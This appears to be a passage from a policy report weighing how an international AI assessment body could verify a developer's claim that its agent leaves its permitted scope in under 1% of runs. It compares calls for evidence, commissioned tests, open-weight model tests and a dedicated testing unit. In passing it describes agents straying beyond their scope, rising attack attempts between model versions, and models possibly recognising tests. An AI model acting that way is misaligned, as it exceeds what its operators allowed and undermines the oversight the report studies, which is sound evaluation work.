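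To examine the 1% claim, the readers would ask for the agent's instructions, the definition of a violation, the number of runs, any runs the company had excluded, and a list of every similar test it had done. Suppose the files showed eight violations in 1,000 runs, a rate of 0.8%, but also showed that in half the runs the agent finished or gave up before it had any opportunity to leave its scope. The rate among the other runs would be 1.6%. The system card would be accurate, but it would mislead a customer planning to give the agent long and difficult tasks.

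The selected customers might know things the developer does not, such as how often the agent has strayed in ordinary work. Aviation and medicine rely heavily on such incident reports. Qinghua Lu, a Panel member, cited both fields in September as examples of how to manage high-risk systems, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. But customers' reports would rarely produce a rate, because few customers would count the runs where nothing went wrong.

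Six weeks for submissions and a month for analysis would just about fit the schedule for May. The Panel could publish whatever the respondents allowed. Outsiders could re-analyse the public submissions but would have to trust the two or three members who had read the confidential ones.

That secrecy lets companies send only favorable files. Pesticide assessors have a list of compulsory tests that shows them what is missing, but the Panel does not. The Panel could protect itself with a rule that confidential evidence may lead it to doubt or narrow a claim but may never be its only reason for endorsing one. A company that wanted credit for a low violation rate would then have to let the Panel publish the counts.

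This would remove much of the reward for sending selected files, but also one of the reasons to reply at all, so the Panel would probably receive fewer submissions. The Panel could at least name the developers that did not reply.

### Commissioned tests

In a commissioned test the assessment body chooses the question, and someone who already has access to the model answers it. The process could work like this:

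1. A working group writes a plan that defines a violation, describes the scenarios and states in advance what result would contradict the company's claim.
2. The Panel announces the test and its expected completion date but keeps the scenarios private, so that the developer cannot prepare the agent for them.
3. Two evaluators with access, such as AISI and METR, agree to carry out the plan. The developer agrees that they may use their access for this purpose and publish the results.
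4. Each evaluator runs the scenarios on a simulated network, scores the transcripts, and then re-scores a sample of the other's.
5. Both evaluators publish their results, and the Panel weighs them alongside the other evidence.

The developer would probably see the scenarios once the runs began on its servers, so the evaluators would need new ones for its next model.

In its July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that evaluators must test the whole deployed system, including its tools, environment and users, and that tests of single agents cannot detect the risks that emerge among many. A good plan would therefore run the agent with the company's safeguards on and off, with careful and careless instructions, and alone and in a group. Groups matter because even a low rate per agent can add up to many incidents. If 1,200 agents, about the number in the Hugging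 Face incident, each had a 1% chance of leaving their scope, about 12 would do so even without encouraging one another.

Combining all those choices gives eight conditions. At 300 runs per condition and $168 per run, the median in one of AISI's network tests, testing them all would cost about $400,000 for each evaluator, not counting the extra cost of running agents in groups. The Panel would probably have to test fewer conditions. Testing a single agent with careless instructions, with and without safeguards, would cost about $100,000.

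The Panel could learn a good deal even from this smaller test. If the agent left its scope in 0.5% of runs with the safeguards on and 12% with them off, the company's claim would be roughly right but would depend almost entirely on the safeguards. A government could then ask how easily a user might get around them. The test would not show how often the agent misbehaves for real customers, whose tasks may look nothing like the scenarios.

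The time needed depends on how much of an existing test the evaluators can reuse. Adapting AISI's scenarios for GPT-6 Astra might take eight to twelve weeks, including negotiations, whereas a new test might take five or six months. The Panel could therefore have a result for its May report only if every party agreed almost immediately. If they were slow, it could publish the result in a thematic brief rather than wait another year.

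The Panel and the evaluators could publish the plan, the counts and the scoring rules immediately, and publish the scenarios once they had stopped using them. Any other evaluator with access to the agent could then repeat the test.

Morse and colleagues came close to proposing that the Panel commission assessments from national AI safety institutes. They wanted a working group on AI capabilities and risks to suggest thresholds for judging risk and to draw on the institutes' assessments. Their working groups would also have published reports every six months, with extra reports on urgent subjects, and could have released preliminary drafts as soon as the group approved them. Early release would suit test results well, because governments could see the results before 40 scientists had agreed on what they meant. But the working group would have used assessments the institutes had already chosen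 to make, whereas commissioning would let the Panel request one.

The most serious objection is that national institutes answer to their governments and cover few countries. A British minister hoping a developer will build a data centre in Britain might prefer that AISI not embarrass the company. CAISI is part of the department that cut off Anthropic's foreign users in June. Most governments have no comparable institute. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the institutions needed for independent assessment "remain embryonic", and most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. A panel of scientists from 37 countries could therefore end up relaying findings from London and California.

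The Panel could guard fairly well against political interference by announcing each test in advance and using both a government institute and a nonprofit. People would notice if the result of an announced test never appeared, and a minister could silence only the institute. The nonprofit, METR, depends on developers' goodwill, so the two evaluators would at least be under different pressures.

The complaint about coverage is harder to address. Institutes and universities elsewhere could follow the same plan on an open-weight model. If teams in Nairobi and London found similar violation rates in that model, governments would have more reason to trust the London team's result for the closed one. The Nairobi team would also gain experience and could contribute scenarios that British testers would not think of. But it still would not have had access to the closed model, and its government might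 reasonably resent that.

### The body's own tests on open-weight models

The Panel could do such tests itself. Four or five members or assistants would download several models, run them on rented or university computers inside a sealed network, and publish the code, the instructions and every transcript. They would not need any developer's permission as long as they followed the models' licences.

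Scientists from most regions could test open-weight models without depending on an American company. The July report listed such models from Europe, the United Arab Emirates, Russia, India, Japan and South Korea, as well as the better-known Chinese and American ones. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI considered it dangerous that nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release, because criminals keep their copies too. But this permanence also helps testers, because a company cannot cut them off after a critical report, and a student in 2030 could rerun a 2027 test on exactly the same weights.

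The drawback is that testers would be studying open-weight models rather than the frontier models themselves. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months. If the length of task that agents can complete doubles every four to seven months, as the Panel reported, then an open-weight agent could complete tasks between half and two-thirds as long as the best closed agent could. That is close enough to be useful for many questions about ability.

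Testing open-weight models is much less useful for questions about behaviour. The rate of attempted attacks on AISI's test more than quadrupled from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, which came from the same company about three months apart. An open-weight model from another company, with different training, could behave far better or far worse than the new agent, so a result for Qwen would neither confirm nor refute the 1% claim.

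The Panel could check the method behind the claim. Suppose its members applied the developer's published procedure to three open-weight models and found violation rates of about 8%, then added one sentence to the instructions listing what was off limits and saw the rates fall to 0.5%. They could tell governments that "under 1%" means little unless the company also publishes its instructions. Because they would have the weights, they could also look for signs that the models recognised the test, which few outsiders can do with a closed model. A simple version might take two or three months, so it could be ready for the May report.

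Readers might still assume the results apply to frontier models in general. The work could also seem unfair to developers that release their weights, since the Panel would publish detailed accounts of faults in their models and nothing comparable about closed ones. The Panel could reduce both problems by presenting the work as a study of testing methods and by using models from several countries, though some newspapers would still rank the models.

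### A testing unit with privileged access

A testing unit would take the most work to set up. The General Assembly would have to authorise it, and someone would have to fund it. The unit would then hire engineers and security staff, agree terms with each developer, and obtain permission from the developers' governments where necessary. Its testers would work separately from the Panel members who write the reports.

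A unit of 12 people might cost $3 million a year in salaries and about as much again in computing, security and travel. It would probably need 18 months to two years to produce its first result, so it could not contribute to the May 2027 report. By the time the unit was ready, the developer would almost certainly have replaced the agent in the example.

The unit could test the same claim about a later agent more thoroughly than anyone working from a fixed plan. If it found a violation rate of 4%, it could read the agent's reasoning that afternoon, revise the instructions the next day, and see whether the rate changed. Under a commission, each revision might need a new agreement with the evaluator and the developer. If the company also shared its logs, the unit could count how often the agent had left its scope in the company's own work. That count may matter more to a customer than any simulation.

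The unit could publish only what its contracts with developers allowed. Other scientists could repeat its tests only with similar access, which most of them could not get.

Some governments want an international institution with far more power than this. According to dpa-AFX, António Guterres noted that the declaration led by Finland and Norway called on states to explore an institution able to "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Verifying that companies or countries meet a standard is closer to auditing than to assessment, so the institution would probably have to be separate from the Panel, much as Lewis Ho and colleagues wanted safety research to be separate.

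The unit probably would not get the consent it needs. The United States objected even to a panel that only reads papers and writes reports. "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies," said Lovelace, an American representative, according to the Inquirer. Lovelace added that authoritarian regimes might influence such bodies and complained about the "nontransparent way" the Panel was chosen.

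Supporters could correctly argue that a testing unit would have no authority over AI, since any developer could refuse it access, but the same argument did not win American support for the Panel. A unit attached to the Safety Report and staffed from countries that the United States trusts would have a better chance of winning that support. However, it would exclude most of the countries without their own testers, which have the most to gain from an international unit.

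Even if every government consented, supporters would have to explain what the unit could do that AISI and METR cannot. Their best answer is probably that it could follow up surprising results for countries that have no institute to ask.

### How the five arrangements compare

The times in the table are this report's own estimates.

| Arrangement | Depth | Speed | Independence | Security risk | Who could repeat it | Consent needed |
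|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter labels | Only what others have published | Days or weeks | The Panel controls the wording but not the evidence | None | Anyone can check the reading, but few can repeat the tests | None |
| Call for evidence | Counts, definitions and some transcripts | 10 to 12 weeks | Companies choose what to send | Moderate, because confidential files could leak | Anyone for public files, almost nobody for confidential ones | Each respondent |
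| Commissioned test | The closed model's behaviour in chosen scenarios | 8 to 12 weeks if adapted, 5 to 6 months if new | The Panel sets the question, but evaluators depend on developers or governments | Low for the Panel, higher for the evaluators | Other evaluators with access | Evaluators, the developer and sometimes a government |
| Open-weight tests | Weights and internal activity, but of a different model | 2 to 3 months | High | Low if the network is sealed | Anyone with enough computing power | None from developers |
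| Testing unit | Potentially the deepest | 18 to 24 months to a first result | It sets its own questions but needs developers' goodwill | High | Very few | The General Assembly, developers and their governments |

An assessment body could use several of these arrangements in turn. By the end of January the Panel could have labelled the 1% claim unchecked. By mid-March it could have asked the company for its counts and run the published method on an open-weight model. It would then have known whether the claim was doubtful enough to justify spending $100,000 on a commissioned test, and which instructions that test should vary.

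### What the present mandates allow

The UN Panel can introduce stricter labels at any time. It can probably also issue a call for evidence, since the UN General Assembly allows it to form working groups and consult outside experts informally. It would need confidentiality rules before it accepted anything secret.

It is less clear whether the Panel could commission tests, because its mandate refers to "existing research". The safest option would be for the Panel to publish the questions it cannot answer, along with a suggested test plan. If AISI or METR chose to carry out the plan and published the result, the Panel could cite it like any other research. If the Panel instead paid an evaluator and owned the result, this would look much more like doing research, and a government that disliked the finding could argue that the Panel had exceeded its mandate.

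The same words make it hard for the Panel to run its own tests on open-weight models. Rerunning someone else's published code to check a result might count as analysis, but designing a new test probably would not. Members could do the work at their universities and publish it under their own names, as long as other members judged it afterwards. A testing unit would need new authority.

Governments could grant that authority at any time. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States", so the Assembly could pass another resolution before its 2027 review of the terms of reference. The Panel cannot recommend this, but its co-chairs may discuss its work with the Assembly up to twice a year and could explain then which claims they had been unable to check.

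Staffing may be as big a problem as authority. Members are unpaid, according to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*, and the UN General Assembly asked them to commit to meeting, drafting and reviewing, but not to testing. The July report credits 21 people in the secretariat with coordination, fundraising, communications, drafting and similar work, but lists none of them in a testing role.

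The three people in the secretariat who helped with drafting answer to the Panel on the substance of the text, although the United Nations University handles their administration. This arrangement would be worth copying for two technical coordinators, who could write test plans and manage submissions for perhaps $500,000 a year. That would be enough for a call for evidence and a few commissioned tests, if someone else paid to run the tests.

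The money would probably have to come from donors, because the UN General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the Panel "within existing resources". A developer should not pay for a test of its own model, and the Panel would do well to refuse money from the developer's competitors too. Governments are more suitable donors, and three already contribute.

The Safety Report can change its procedures more freely, because it would not need a vote of the General Assembly. A public call for evidence would fit the commitment to an open process that the UK government lists among the report's principles. The report can also draw on a larger group of specialists, since more than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, according to the page for *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026).

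Commissioned tests would still depart from the Bletchley promise not to produce new material, so the chair would be wise to consult the countries on the advisory panel first. AISI is the obvious choice to run the tests, but its role in the secretariat would make that awkward. The writers could instead give the work to METR or another country's institute, or have AISI run the tests jointly with one of them.
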